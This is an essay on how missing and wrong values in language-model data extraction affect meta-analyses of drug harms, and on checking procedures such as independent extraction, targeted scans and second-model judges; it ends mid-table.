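Reviewers usually display a meta-analysis as a forest plot, a chart with one row for each trial. As Deeks and colleagues describe it, a block marks the trial's estimate and a horizontal line through the block shows its confidence interval. Trials with more weight have larger blocks. A diamond at the bottom shows the pooled result.

Suppose the machine had extracted the bleeding figures but entered 3 instead of 30. The pooled ratio would be 33/37 = 0.89, which is even further from the correct 1.62 than the result without the trial. But the error would be easy to see on the plot. The example trial's block would be at 0.25, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.88, while the other three are at 1.00 or above. The drug would seem to prevent bleeding only in that trial. The misplaced block would also be the largest, because a trial's weight in this method depends on the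 events in its control arm, which the error did not change. The usual test for inconsistency between trials might not detect the error, since it gives a P value of about 0.15 for these four, so someone has to check the plot for a trial that differs from the rest.

If the example trial's row is missing, the plot shows three blocks between 1.00 and 1.38. With the correct figures, the trial's block would be at 2.50, so the plot looks more consistent without it. A reader could notice that the review includes four trials and the plot only three, but such a gap is common because many trials don't report every outcome.

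### Missing by chance and missing for a reason

Suppose the machine loses one of the four rows at random. The pooled ratio is 1.72 without trial A, 1.82 without B, 1.69 without C and 1.20 without the example trial. These average 1.61, almost exactly the correct 1.62. Random losses therefore don't push the result up or down on average, but mainly make it less precise. Without trial A, for example, the interval widens to between 1.10 and 2.71, but the conclusion is the same. But a review team gets only one of these four results, and with so few trials it could be the misleading 1.20.

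Losses are more serious when they depend on the results. *ROB-ME*, a tool for assessing the risk of bias from missing evidence, covers results that go unreported because of their size, direction or P value. The remaining evidence then differs systematically from the missing evidence, and adding more trials with the same problem doesn't correct the error.

A trial's investigators decide what goes in the article and what goes in the supplement, and their choices limit what a language model can extract from the article alone, even if there is no obvious reason for the model itself to skip unfavourable results. *Adverse effects*, another chapter of Cochrane's handbook (Peryer, Golder and colleagues, 2024), cites several comparisons between journal articles and other documents about the same trials. In one set of comparisons, a median of 95% of the unpublished versions contained data on adverse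 effects, against 46% of the published ones. For trials of the obesity drug orlistat, the journal articles included only 3% to 33% of the adverse events that investigators had recorded in the full study reports.

A review team that collects those other documents but gives the model only the articles will probably underestimate harm. Brief reporting can lead the team to overestimate it. If a trial that found more bleeding prints a table, while one that found no difference reports that in a sentence, a model that extracts data more reliably from tables than from sentences will make the drug look more harmful than it is.

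The direction of the bias can also differ between benefits and harms. In an analysis of 802 meta-analyses of benefit and 304 of safety from Cochrane reviews, described by Peryer and colleagues, statistically significant results in favour of a treatment were more likely to be included than non-significant ones, whereas results showing no evidence of harm were more likely to be included than those showing significant evidence of harm. If extraction tools omit results in the same pattern, treatments will look more effective and safer than they are. The tests of these tools described earlier counted missing items but don't show whether the missing results were favourable.

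### An adverse event recorded as zero

A missing adverse event can also become a false number. Someone preparing the analysis may see no bleeding figures for the example trial, assume that nobody bled and enter zero for both arms.

Peryer and colleagues generally recommend against recording zero events unless the study report clearly lists zero. A table of serious adverse effects may not include every event relevant to a review, and a sentence such as "no serious harms were found" may not define "serious". Even if the report gives a zero, they advise checking whether the investigators actively looked for the event or waited for patients to mention it.

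The damage from a false zero depends on the measure. A trial with no events in either arm contributes nothing to a pooled risk ratio, so in the example the ratio would stay at 1.20. But the pooled risk difference would fall from 3.3 to 2.5 extra patients with bleeding per 1,000, when the correct figure is 11.5. The review would also seem to have bleeding data on 4,000 patients when it has data on only 3,000. The *PRISMA harms checklist*, a guide to reporting harms in systematic reviews, warns that inadequate reporting can make a treatment seem safe when its safety is uncertain. False zeros make this worse because they look like evidence that investigators counted bleeding and found none.

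### A missing subgroup

A missing subgroup result usually leaves the main estimate unchanged. Suppose the example trial's primary outcome is stroke, which affected 50 of 500 patients on the drug and 70 of 500 on control, a risk ratio of 0.71. Among patients under 75, 15 of 300 on the drug and 35 of 300 on control had a stroke, a ratio of 0.43. Among older patients, 35 of 200 had a stroke in each arm, a ratio of 1.00.

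In this trial, the drug reduced strokes by 29% overall but did not benefit older patients. If the form has no row for age, the review will give the overall result without that difference. Older patients may then take the drug and risk bleeding, even though every number on the form is correct and the forest plot has all its rows.

Subgroup differences in a single trial often arise by chance, so one missing result may not matter much. Reviewers can test whether a difference is real by comparing it across trials, but they can't do this if the machine omits subgroup rows from most of the reports. Readers may not find the absence of this analysis odd. *Effect of important modifiers on harmful effects in evidence synthesis practice* (2023) found that meta-analyses of adverse events did not sufficiently investigate the factors that could make a harm larger or smaller.

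### Errors in published reviews of harms

*Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, BMJ, 2022) measured how often extraction errors occur in real reviews and how much they change the results. The study covered 201 systematic reviews of adverse events from 2015 to 2020, before review teams began using large language models for extraction. The reviews contained 829 meta-analyses with at least five trials each. Four of the researchers checked the numbers that the reviews had used for 10,386 trials against the original articles, supplements, ClinicalTrials.gov and drug companies' websites. A mismatch did not count as an error if the reviewers had obtained the data directly from the trial's investigators.

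Xu and colleagues could not reproduce the data for 1,762 (17.0%) of the trials. Errors affected at least one trial in 66.8% of the meta-analyses and at least one meta-analysis in 85.1% of the reviews. They sorted the errors into five types.

| Type | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 49.2% | 482 patients with heart failure instead of 68 (482 was the number who stopped treatment because of toxicity) |
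| Ambiguous | 29.9% | 9 and 17 patients with heart failure, from a trial that reported only a total of 14 cardiac events |
| Zero assumption | 12.5% | No severe infections in either arm, from a trial that did not report severe infections |
| Misidentification | 6.5% | A trial's results for diarrhoea left out of the meta-analysis of diarrhoea |
| Mismatching | 1.9% | Arms of 55 and 53 patients entered as 53 and 55 |

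Missing items made up at most 6.5% of the errors, because they fall only under misidentification, which also covers trials that did not belong in a meta-analysis and trials that reviewers had counted twice. Xu and colleagues started from the numbers in the published reviews, much as someone checking from the form starts from its entries, so they had little chance of discovering an adverse event that a review had never analysed. The low percentage is therefore not evidence that people rarely leave out adverse events.

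The zero assumptions were nearly twice as common as all the misidentification errors combined. In each case, the reviewers found no information about an outcome and assumed that no patient had experienced it. The practice that Peryer and colleagues warn against therefore does occur in published reviews.

Two people extracted the data in a reported 83.1% of the reviews. Reviews that reported a second extractor or a check did not have clearly lower odds of error (odds ratio 0.9, 95% interval 0.3 to 2.5), but the interval is too wide to rule out a substantial benefit.

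Xu and colleagues corrected the data in 288 meta-analyses that had errors and recalculated the results. They excluded any with ambiguous errors because nobody could know the right numbers. The estimate changed by at least 20% in 37 meta-analyses (12.8%) and by at least 50% in 13 (4.5%). The direction of the effect reversed in 10 (3.5%), and 19 (6.6%) gained or lost statistical significance. In one of those 19, an odds ratio of 3.82 that had indicated significant harm became 0.93 after correction. In another, a non-significant 1.35 became a significant 1.65.

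Most of the errors made little difference to the conclusions. Earlier research had also found mostly minor effects, but Xu and colleagues point out that it dealt with outcomes measured on a scale. Errors matter more in counts of rare events. In their example, two of 50 patients die in one arm and one of 50 in the other, and misreading the two deaths as one reduces the risk ratio from 2 to 1.

The study can't show whether missing items or wrong values did more damage. Of the 288 recalculated meta-analyses, 200 had only numerical errors. Another 16 had only misidentification errors, which was too few to analyze separately.

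### Meta-analyses with rows taken out

*Accelerating evidence synthesis for safety assessment through ClinicalTrials.gov platform* tested a faster way of doing reviews, but its results also show how losing trials affects a meta-analysis. Several of the researchers had worked on the BMJ study, and they reused many of its reviews. After correcting the errors they could, they ran 502 meta-analyses of drug harms twice, first with all the trials and then with only those that had posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The second run kept a median of 70% of the trials.

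Depending on the statistical method, the estimate changed by more than 20% in about 17% to 23% of the meta-analyses. The direction reversed in 5% to 9%, and statistical significance changed in 10% to 17%. About four-fifths of the changes in significance were from significant to non-significant, as in the bleeding example, which is what one would expect with fewer patients.

All these rates are higher than the corresponding ones in the BMJ study, so missing rows seem to have changed results more often than rows with errors did. The comparison is rough, because the faster method removed about 30% of the trials, whereas errors affected a median of about 21% of the trials in the meta-analyses that had errors. Also, the trials dropped out because they had no usable results on the registry, and a language model may overlook quite different results.

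### When a wrong value does more damage

Many missing items have almost no effect on a synthesis. If the bleeding review had a fifth trial with 50 patients in each arm and one case of bleeding in each, leaving it out would change the pooled ratio from 1.61 to 1.62. Even losing many trials can make little difference. One meta-analysis in the ClinicalTrials.gov study covered suicidal thoughts in people taking the anti-smoking drug varenicline. Removing 9 of its 20 trials changed the odds ratio only from 0.58 to 0.62, and neither result was statistically significant.

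A single wrong value, on the other hand, can make one trial outweigh all the others. The machine entered a standard error as the standard deviation for one of the example trial's secondary outcomes, which made the spread about 22 times too small. When reviewers pool differences between means, they commonly weight each trial by 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so the example trial would get 500 times its proper weight. In a meta-analysis of four equally precise trials, it would have more than 99% of the total weight. If the machine had left out the standard deviation, the review would have lost this trial but kept the other three.

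This error should be visible on the forest plot as a large block with almost no line through it, but other wrong values look ordinary. If the machine had entered 13 instead of 30 for the patients who bled on the drug in the example trial, that trial's risk ratio would be 1.08, between those of trials A and B, and nothing on the plot would look unusual. The pooled ratio would be 43/37 = 1.16, with an interval of about 0.75 to 1.80. This estimate is slightly further from the correct result than the 1.20 from leaving the trial out, but it would appear more precise because its interval is narrower.

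These examples don't support giving every missing item in extraction the extra weight that Kitchenham and colleagues recommend for missed studies in screening.

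## Procedures that make people look for missing items

A review team can't tell which missing items would change its results until someone finds them. Several procedures require people to go back to the trial's report and look, but they take very different amounts of work. Researchers have tested only some of these procedures, mostly on forms filled in by people rather than machines.

### Links from each entry to its source

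Some extraction tools link every entry to the passage it came from. In Elicit, clicking an entry shows the quotation, table or figure behind it, and the company says this keeps checking from using up the time the tool saves. Links mainly help checkers catch commission errors. In the example trial, a checker who followed the link for the standard error would go straight to the right table and could read the column heading. The serious bleeding figures, however, have no row and therefore no link, and a "not reported" entry has no passage to link to.

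The best test of such links predates language-model extraction. Saldanha, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, planned a randomised trial of software that shows the article beside the form and lets the extractor link each answer to a place in the text. The 52 participants worked in pairs, each made up of a less experienced person and someone who had written at least three published reviews. Every pair extracted data from six articles, two under each of three approaches. In the first two, the less experienced person filled in the form, with links in one and without them in the other, and their partner checked it. In the third, both filled in a form independently and then settled their differences. An error was any difference from an answer key that two investigators had prepared.

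| Approach | Items with an error | Time per article, compared with independent extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Checking, with links | 17% | 46 minutes less |
| Checking, without links | 16% | About 66 minutes less |
| Independent extraction by two people | 15% | |

The links did not reduce errors. The odds of an error were 8% higher with links than without, although the 95% interval ran from 1% lower to 17% higher, and the work took 20 minutes longer per article. *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, an earlier report of the trial by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, gives about 90 minutes for checking with or without links and 142 for independent extraction. Both analyses include the time people spent placing pins, which a language model can do for them, so links could still speed up the check itself.

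A team could also look for tables and files that no entry links to. In the example trial, this check would show that nothing on the form came from the supplement. It would not reveal the missing subgroup result if that result was in the same table as the primary outcome.

### Checking from the source in practice

Someone checking from the source reads the article and every supplement with the review's plan at hand, and lists each result the review wants before opening the form. The list doesn't need numbers, since a note such as "serious bleeding, supplement" is enough to show that the form lacks a row. The checker can then look up the displayed values as usual.

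Having the checker read the whole report and list its results addresses omission errors directly, because the checker then reads passages that no entry points to. In the invented example of the three steps, reading every relevant passage more than doubled the share of missing items found, but nobody has measured this effect. The main drawback is the reading time, since this work is already a good part of an extraction.

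A general instruction to look for gaps takes less effort, but many gaps remain. In the six reviews where Gartlehner and colleagues compared Claude and a checker with two people, both teams had been told to check for completeness. According to Gartlehner's slides, 5.5% of all data items were still missing after the check on the forms Claude had filled in, and 6.5% were missing on the human-only forms. Entries in the wrong place, wrong calculations and invented data together made up 3.3% of items for each team. The checkers may have taken "completeness" to mean that no cell was blank. The poor results of warnings and instructions in the flight experiments are another reason to prefer a required step, such as a written list, to a reminder.

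### Extracting before seeing the machine's output

In a stricter procedure, one person fills in a blank form without seeing the model's, and the team then compares the two. Someone rechecks the report wherever the forms differ, which can expose both missing items and wrong values. This takes as much human time as an ordinary extraction, plus the time for the comparison, and the model replaces only the second extractor. The closest evidence comes from comparisons between people, none of which involved language models.

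Only one such comparison of checking with independent extraction came before the Data Abstraction Assistant trial. In *Comparison of single versus double data extraction* (2006), Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues had two pairs of reviewers extract data from 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders. One pair extracted the data independently, while in the other pair one person extracted and the other checked. The checked forms had about 22% more errors, in relative terms, but independent extraction took an average of 49 minutes longer. The pooled results hardly differed.

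In *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, most of the difference in errors between the two methods came from wrong values, on which they differed by 52.9%, compared with 6.6% on omissions. If checkers mainly overlooked missing items, independent extraction should have had its largest advantage on omissions, but its advantage was larger on wrong values. The same P value, 0.308, appears with omissions in the review's table and with wrong values in its text, so one of the two is probably a mistake.

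However, this is weak evidence against the usual claim, because the study had four extractors and one topic. Also, its reference standard was one person's extraction checked by a statistician, so a result that both overlooked could not count as an omission.

In the larger trial, independent extraction was barely more accurate than checking without links (errors in 15% of items versus 16%). These rates combine omissions and incorrect entries. Li (2025) has since released the trial's data in *Develop, Test, and Disseminate a New Technology to Modernize Data Abstraction*, which should now make it possible to count each type of error on the checked forms.

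One analysis of the trial does separate omissions from incorrect entries, but for people who were extracting independently. *Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?*, by E, Saldanha and colleagues, reports omissions of 45% and incorrect entries of 5% for outcomes and results. (These must be shares of items, not of errors, because they add up to only 50%.) The form may have inflated the omission figure. Extractors recorded which outcomes an article reported and then filled in several fields for each one, so overlooking a single yes-or-no outcome in a two-arm trial could leave nine fields empty. Even so, people without a completed form to check left out far more results than they entered incorrectly.

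If two such people each overlook 45% of the results, and their oversights are unrelated, about 20% of the results will be overlooked by both (0.45 × 0.45). Comparing their forms can't recover those results. In the trial, settling differences reduced errors, but errors remained common for outcomes and results.

The same figures suggest that checking removed roughly a quarter of the errors, whereas Saldanha and colleagues had assumed it would remove half when they planned the trial. Less experienced people extracting independently made errors in 21% of all items, compared with 16% when people with similar experience filled in the form and a colleague checked it.

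*Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial, in which 100 postgraduate students extracted data from trials of drugs and of other treatments, followed by a double-check. The title of the 2024 preprint gives the conclusion: *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis*.

Teams can reduce the work by extracting only some of the data twice. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* suggests concentrating on critical items such as primary outcomes, with less effort on patient characteristics and additional outcomes. That makes sense for catching wrong values, but the priorities should probably be reversed for missing items, because results in the abstract and main tables, such as primary outcomes, are the hardest to overlook.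 A team worried about omissions might have its second person extract only adverse events and subgroup results.

### Estimating what both extractors missed

With two independent extractions, reviewers can also estimate how many items both extractors missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and counting how many fish in the next catch are marked.

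Suppose a person finds 40 wanted items in a trial's report, the model finds 36, and 32 items are on both lists. The model has found 32 of the person's 40 items, or 80%. If it found the same share of everything in the report, then its 36 items are 80% of the total, which makes the total

40 × 36 / 32 = 45

The two lists together contain 40 + 36 − 32 = 44 different items, so about one item is missing from both. With counts this small, chance also affects the estimate, and a true total of 47 would not be surprising.

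The estimate is too low if both extractors skip the same part of the report. Suppose neither opens the supplement, which contains ten more wanted items. The counts are still 40, 36 and 32, so the estimate is still 45, but the true total is 55.

The estimate is also too low if both extractors read everything but find the same items hard. For example, if a report has 30 prominent items and 20 obscure ones, each extractor might have a 95% chance of finding any prominent item and a 30% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each would find 34.5 items and they would share about 28.9, which gives an estimate of about 41 when the true total is 50. Trial reports contain both prominent and obscure results, so it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

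Only one of the two has to search evenly, though. Suppose 40 items are in the article and 10 in the supplement. The model is given only the article and finds 30 items. A person reads both documents and finds 80% of the items in each, or 40 in all, including 24 of the model's 30. The estimated total is then 30 × 40 / 24 = 50, which is correct even though the model never had the supplement.

The calculation doesn't work if one extractor has seen the other's form. If a person starts from the model's 36 items, keeps them all and adds four, the person's list has 40 items and shares 36 with the model's. The estimate is then 36 × 40 / 36 = 40, which is the number of items already found. It would be 40 no matter how many items both had missed, so an ordinary check of a machine's form can't be used to estimate how many items are missing.

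Failing to match different words for the same event, such as "fatigue" in one list and "tiredness" in the other, makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

### Required answers and targeted scans

A fixed list of outcomes gives every missing item a row that someone has to fill in. Before seeing any output, the team lists every outcome, time point and subgroup it wants. Each row must contain either a result or "not reported", and anyone who enters "not reported" must also record where they looked, for example "methods section, all tables, supplement". In the example trial, serious bleeding and the subgroup result by age would have had rows, and a "not reported" supported only by a search of the abstract would have looked suspicious. The procedure takes planning time and makes the form longer.

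Some evidence supports listing the items people should look for. In the benchmark by Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, recall rose sharply when the instructions named the outcomes. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* likewise says that a detailed protocol and instructions for data entry should reduce omissions. But a list doesn't ensure that people find everything on it. The forms in the Data Abstraction Assistant trial also had a fixed list of outcomes, and people working from them still left out 45% of the outcome and result items.

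Requiring an answer can also replace blanks with false "not reported" entries. Gartlehner recommends prompting the model to record "not reported" for any item it can't find. This avoids ambiguous blanks, but if the model misses an item that the trial did report, it will record that item as unreported. If the model also writes the note of where it looked, someone has to verify that note too, so a person should do the search and write the note.

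A targeted scan is a quicker way to test such entries. For serious bleeding, the checker could search the article and every supplement for "bleed", "haemorrhage", "hemorrhage" and "transfusion". This takes a few minutes, and in the example trial it would lead them to the table in the supplement.

*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on security flaws in software. A language model drafted a record of each of 111 papers. Wherever a record marked a paper as meeting a graded criterion, it had to include a word-for-word quotation as evidence, and the records contain 729 quotations. A quotation can't prove that a paper never mentions something, so the researchers checked entries that recorded an absence by running targeted scans of the full text.

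Those absences mattered to the survey's results. For example, 49 of 90 datasets did not address whether a program's training data overlapped with its test data, and every false absence would have inflated that count. The procedure took a lot of work, because Nong and colleagues also checked every record against its paper field by field.

A scan can show that a "not reported" entry is wrong by finding the result, but finding nothing doesn't prove the entry is correct, because the report may use a word nobody thought of or print the table as an image that the search can't read. Scans also need search terms, so they work for outcomes on the team's list but not for an adverse event that nobody expected.

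### Protocols, registries and supplements

Some missing items are in documents that nobody gave to the model. In Cochrane's handbook, Li and colleagues note that trial registers, regulatory documents and full study reports are increasingly available. They therefore advise review teams to decide which sources are likely to hold the most useful information and to plan how to resolve inconsistencies between sources.

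One way to look for missing items is to list the outcomes in the trial's protocol and registry entry and compare that list with the extraction form. If a listed outcome is not on the form, either the extraction missed it or the investigators never reported it, and a search of the article and supplements should show which. This procedure can also catch outcomes that the form wrongly marks "not reported", and it distinguishes both kinds of extraction error from selective reporting.

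A protocol is less help with adverse events because nobody can list them in advance, so the checker needs the results themselves. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, has separate tables of serious and other adverse events for trials that have posted results, and the checker can go through them row by row. Supplements often contain similar tables.

Checking a trial's posted results would probably turn up harms that the journal article leaves out. In the comparisons that Peryer and colleagues cite, unpublished versions contained data on adverse effects far more often than journal articles did. But those comparisons don't measure how much a checker would recover in practice, and many trials have no posted results.

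Finding the documents and resolving disagreements takes time. A registry may cover a longer period than the article, so a different event count isn't necessarily an error. Extraction trials can also fail to detect omissions. Saldanha and colleagues used one article per trial and no registry data, so an adverse event that appeared only in a registry could not count as an omission.

### What current guidance asks for

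Cochrane requires that two people extract outcome data independently. A person who corrects a form filled in by a model is not extracting independently, so this arrangement does not meet a literal reading of the requirement.

The joint position of Cochrane and its partner organisations relies on the RAISE definition of human verification. That definition clearly covers the accuracy of what the form shows, but it doesn't explicitly require completeness.

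The guidance's alternative is to validate the tool within the review. This comes closer to requiring completeness if the team measures recall, as Cochrane's own evaluation project does. Kitchenham and colleagues, who write mainly for software engineers, recommend comparing a tool's output with the results of at least two human researchers. If those researchers work without seeing the output, the comparison can reveal items the tool missed.

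Some research teams, including those testing Claude, ask checkers to verify completeness as well as accuracy. A review team can add the same requirement to its protocol. It can also tell the checker which documents to read and ask the checker to list the results in them before opening the form.

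## Using a second model to look for missing items

Rereading every article and supplement takes a person many hours, so a review team might have a second language model search for missing items. In tests so far, models were much worse at noticing that something was missing from a text than at spotting something that did not belong. They did better when they answered a separate question about each item, but still overlooked most of what was missing.

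### Finding deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple version of the problem. They deleted about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. They showed a model the original and the shortened version together and asked it to list the deleted lines. An ordinary file-comparison program could do this perfectly.

A model could achieve perfect recall by copying out the whole original, so Fu and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

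F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6%. No model scored above 40% on the code.

The researchers also tested whether three of the models could find lines from Harry Potter inserted into the poems and code. The models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. When lines were deleted instead, the same models scored between 30% and 74% on poems and between 29% and 36% on code, an average drop of about 57 points.

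Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, which a language model uses to weight the parts of a text that matter for the next word. The model can give weight to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing in the shortened version to weight. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The three models' average scores rose by 42% in relative terms, and Claude's rose from 66.9% to 83.3%.

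This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker shows where the gap is and would help any reader. A labelled blank cell on an extraction form is such a marker, but a row the machine never created has none.

The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Part of this may be arithmetic, since the same number of false alarms lowers precision more when there are fewer real gaps. The result is still discouraging for data extraction, where a team would want the second model to find the last few gaps in a form that is already fairly complete.

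The benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranked these 2025 models at the top in June 2026, so its scores don't show how well the more capable models released since then perform. A study from August 2026 used newer models on a harder task.

### Judging whole notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* examined whether a model can check the notes that AI software drafts from recorded medical consultations. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair contained every fact on a list drawn from the consultation's transcript, and the other was the same note with one change. The change removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered something in the other 202.

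A "judge" here is a model that reads the transcript and a note and assesses the note. The researchers tested eight judge designs, which combined three choices: whether the judge looked only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether it was asked once or eight times. They measured how often each design rated the flawed note below the clean one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 for missing facts.

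A review team would have no clean copy to compare a form against. Judging one note at a time, the best design flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judges that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the clean ones. Asking about gaps mostly led to more flags on both kinds of notes.

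Rewording the instructions, taking several votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not produce a usable detector either. A Gemini model showed the same gap between detecting added and missing content, although one design using it flagged about 20% of the notes with a missing fact and fewer than 4% of the clean ones. So how well a judge works on single notes depends on the model.

The result also depends on the settings. The researchers had the eight designs answer without reasoning first, to keep costs down. When they let one design reason at length, its score for missing facts rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the pairs. The lack of reasoning explains part of the poor result, but reasoning also improved the judge's scores for added and altered content, so the gap between those scores and its score for missing facts remained.

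### Listing the facts, then checking each one

The researchers got better results when they replaced the question "Is anything missing?" with many questions about what was present. One version of this procedure has separate steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation. It has not seen the note, so the note can't influence the list.
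2. A model removes duplicates and facts that the transcript does not support, then grades how serious it would be to leave out each of the others.
3. For each remaining fact, a model answers whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all. It then takes a second look at the facts it judged absent.
4. The procedure flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

Each question in the third step gives the model something specific to search for, which the open question does not.

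The other version uses a single prompt, written by a prompt-optimising program, for both listing and checking, and lets the model reason at length. The model scores the note from 0 to 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag.

| Method | Notes with a missing fact that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs, score from 0 to 10 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List, then check, in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
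| List, then check, in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both versions did better on critical facts, catching 39.7% and 58.9%. Overall, their detection rates were about the same as those of the physicians who caught a quarter to a third of the omissions in patient messages.

With detection rates this low, a flag is much more informative than the lack of one. Suppose 20 of a team's 40 notes lack a fact. The version with separate steps would flag about 5 of the 20 and at most one or two of the others, so most flags would be right. But about 15 of the 35 or so unflagged notes would also lack a fact, or about 44%, which is not much better than the 50% the team started with.

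Answering separately for each fact seems to matter more than having the list. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result for missing facts rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate answer for each fact, it was 0.79. Averaging those answers into a completeness score loses much of the benefit, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with a fact removed contained 92.9%. A review team should therefore ask the model to name the missing items rather than give a percentage.

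Both versions usually missed the omission when the note still mentioned the removed fact elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the version with separate steps flagged none and the single prompt flagged 4. The remaining mention was usually under a different heading, where a reader looking under the correct one would not find it.

The version with separate steps was also worse than all eight ordinary designs at detecting added or altered content. It scored only 0.66 because an invented statement doesn't remove anything from the list of facts. A team that uses it would need another check for wrong values.

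### How far the results on notes apply to trial reports

The researchers work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools of this kind, and they designed the version with separate steps themselves. They have published their prompts and results, so others can repeat the test. They also built the pairs of notes by listing facts from transcripts, which could favour a method that does the same. But a cruder listing method with different prompts distinguished flawed notes from clean ones about as well, so that similarity probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

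The rates changed considerably when the researchers ran the same methods on 261 real notes from three commercial products. The version with separate steps flagged 51.7% of the notes with a known missing fact, but also 22.4% of those in which an earlier audit had confirmed no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may have been real gaps that the audit missed or considered too minor to count.

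The listing step is probably harder for trial reports than for consultations. In a test on invented consultations, the listing model recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the human authors had written down. The older models in the benchmark by Li, Mathrani and Susnjak left out many of the statistical results in trial reports. Newer models would probably do better, but if the second model misses a result while making its list, no later step can recover it.

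Missing items should be less open to dispute in extraction forms than in doctors' notes, because a review team can write down in advance which results it wants. A doctor can reasonably leave many facts out of a note, so it is often unclear whether an omission is a fault. When the researchers made the version with separate steps flag less serious omissions too, it caught 59.0% of the notes with a missing fact but also flagged 35.7% of the clean ones.

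### A model that approved wrong entries

The eight judge designs were fairly good at recognising altered content, but a second model can also miss errors in the data it is shown. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a person's extraction from ten documents on planning policy and health. The extraction was for a scoping review, which maps the literature on a broad subject. The researchers had planted 39 errors in the extracted data, including wrong publication dates, swapped rows and columns, and random sentences.

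The model caught 2 of the 39 errors: one of the ten wrong dates and one of the four random sentences. It confirmed the other entries as correct, sometimes citing page numbers for text that was not on those pages. Someone reading such a confirmation would probably see no reason to open the document.

None of the planted errors was a deletion, so the test doesn't show how well the model would have found missing items. On the original extraction, without planted errors, the model proposed 38 additions to the key findings. The researchers considered 8 potentially useful, and most of the others repeated what was already there. Nobody knew how many additions the extraction needed, so these results don't give a detection rate.

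Stewart-Evans and colleagues ran this test in autumn 2024 on a model that is now old. The task was also hard, because the instructions were deliberately simple, the researchers uploaded five documents at a time, and the model had to check long passages of text rather than single numbers. A current model that checks one entry against one article would very likely catch more. The result is still a good reason for a team to test a second model with a few planted errors, including deletions, before relying on it.

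### When both models miss the same items

Some teams might have two models extract the data independently and compare the forms. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tried this with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery in young patients. Each model filled in 48 fields per study, or 384 in all, and a surgical resident graded each answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

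Both models were fully correct in 315 fields (82%). The paper reports that at least one was fully correct in 365 (95.1%), but its table and its counts by data type both add up to 339 (88.3%). If 339 is correct, neither model was fully correct in 45 fields.

GPT-5.2 fell short in 56 of the 384 fields and Gemini in 58. Both fell short in 45 of the same fields, compared with about 8 (56 × 58 / 384) expected if their failures were unrelated. Gemini fell short in 15% of all fields, but in 80% of the fields where GPT-5.2 did.

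By the paper's own figures, agreement between the models adds little assurance, though the paper suggests that users can be more confident when the models agree. The models received the same grade in 358 fields, and both were correct in 315 of these (88%). GPT-5.2's answers were correct in 85% of all fields. Two incorrect answers can differ from each other, and if every such pair did, about 92% of matching answers would be correct. A person who checked only the fields with different grades would check 26 fields and could miss up to 43 faulty ones.

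These were mostly partial answers that lacked a detail such as a range, not whole missing rows. Some of the overlap may also come from the scoring, since a mistake in the reference standard counts against both models. But we would expect two models that read the same documents under the same instructions to share some failures. Neither can find what is in a supplement that nobody uploaded, and both may overlook a result that an article gives under an unusual name or in an awkward table.

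This matters because a second model is useful only for the items that the first one left out. Suppose the first model leaves out 20 items, and the second finds 85% of all items in the reports. If their failures were unrelated, the second would find 17 of the 20. If their failures overlapped as much as in the orthopaedic study, it would find about 4. The team would then see two forms that agree almost everywhere, with 16 items missing from both. For the same reason, an estimate of the total number of items based on the overlap between two extractors would be too low.

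A model's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value as a checker. A team can learn more by having a person list the results in a few trial reports without seeing either form. The team can then count how many of the first model's missing items the second model finds.

Using a model from another company may not change much. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who also ran the study of judges, had models from two companies review possible errors in clinical notes. Adding the more lenient model to the stricter one, with a third model to settle disagreements, changed the share of notes with a confirmed error by one percentage point. The stricter model accepted 9.3% of the possible errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The models were reviewing errors that had already been proposed, so the audit doesn't measure whether they miss the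 same items, but it does show how much the instructions affected the results.

### Checking the example trial

To use the list-then-check procedure on the example trial, the team gives a second model the article, the supplement and the review's plan, but not the extraction form. The model lists every result the plan calls for, with the page and the numbers. The team then gives it the form and asks about each result in turn. If the listing step works perfectly, the check gives these answers.

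| Result on the second model's list | What the form shows | Answer |
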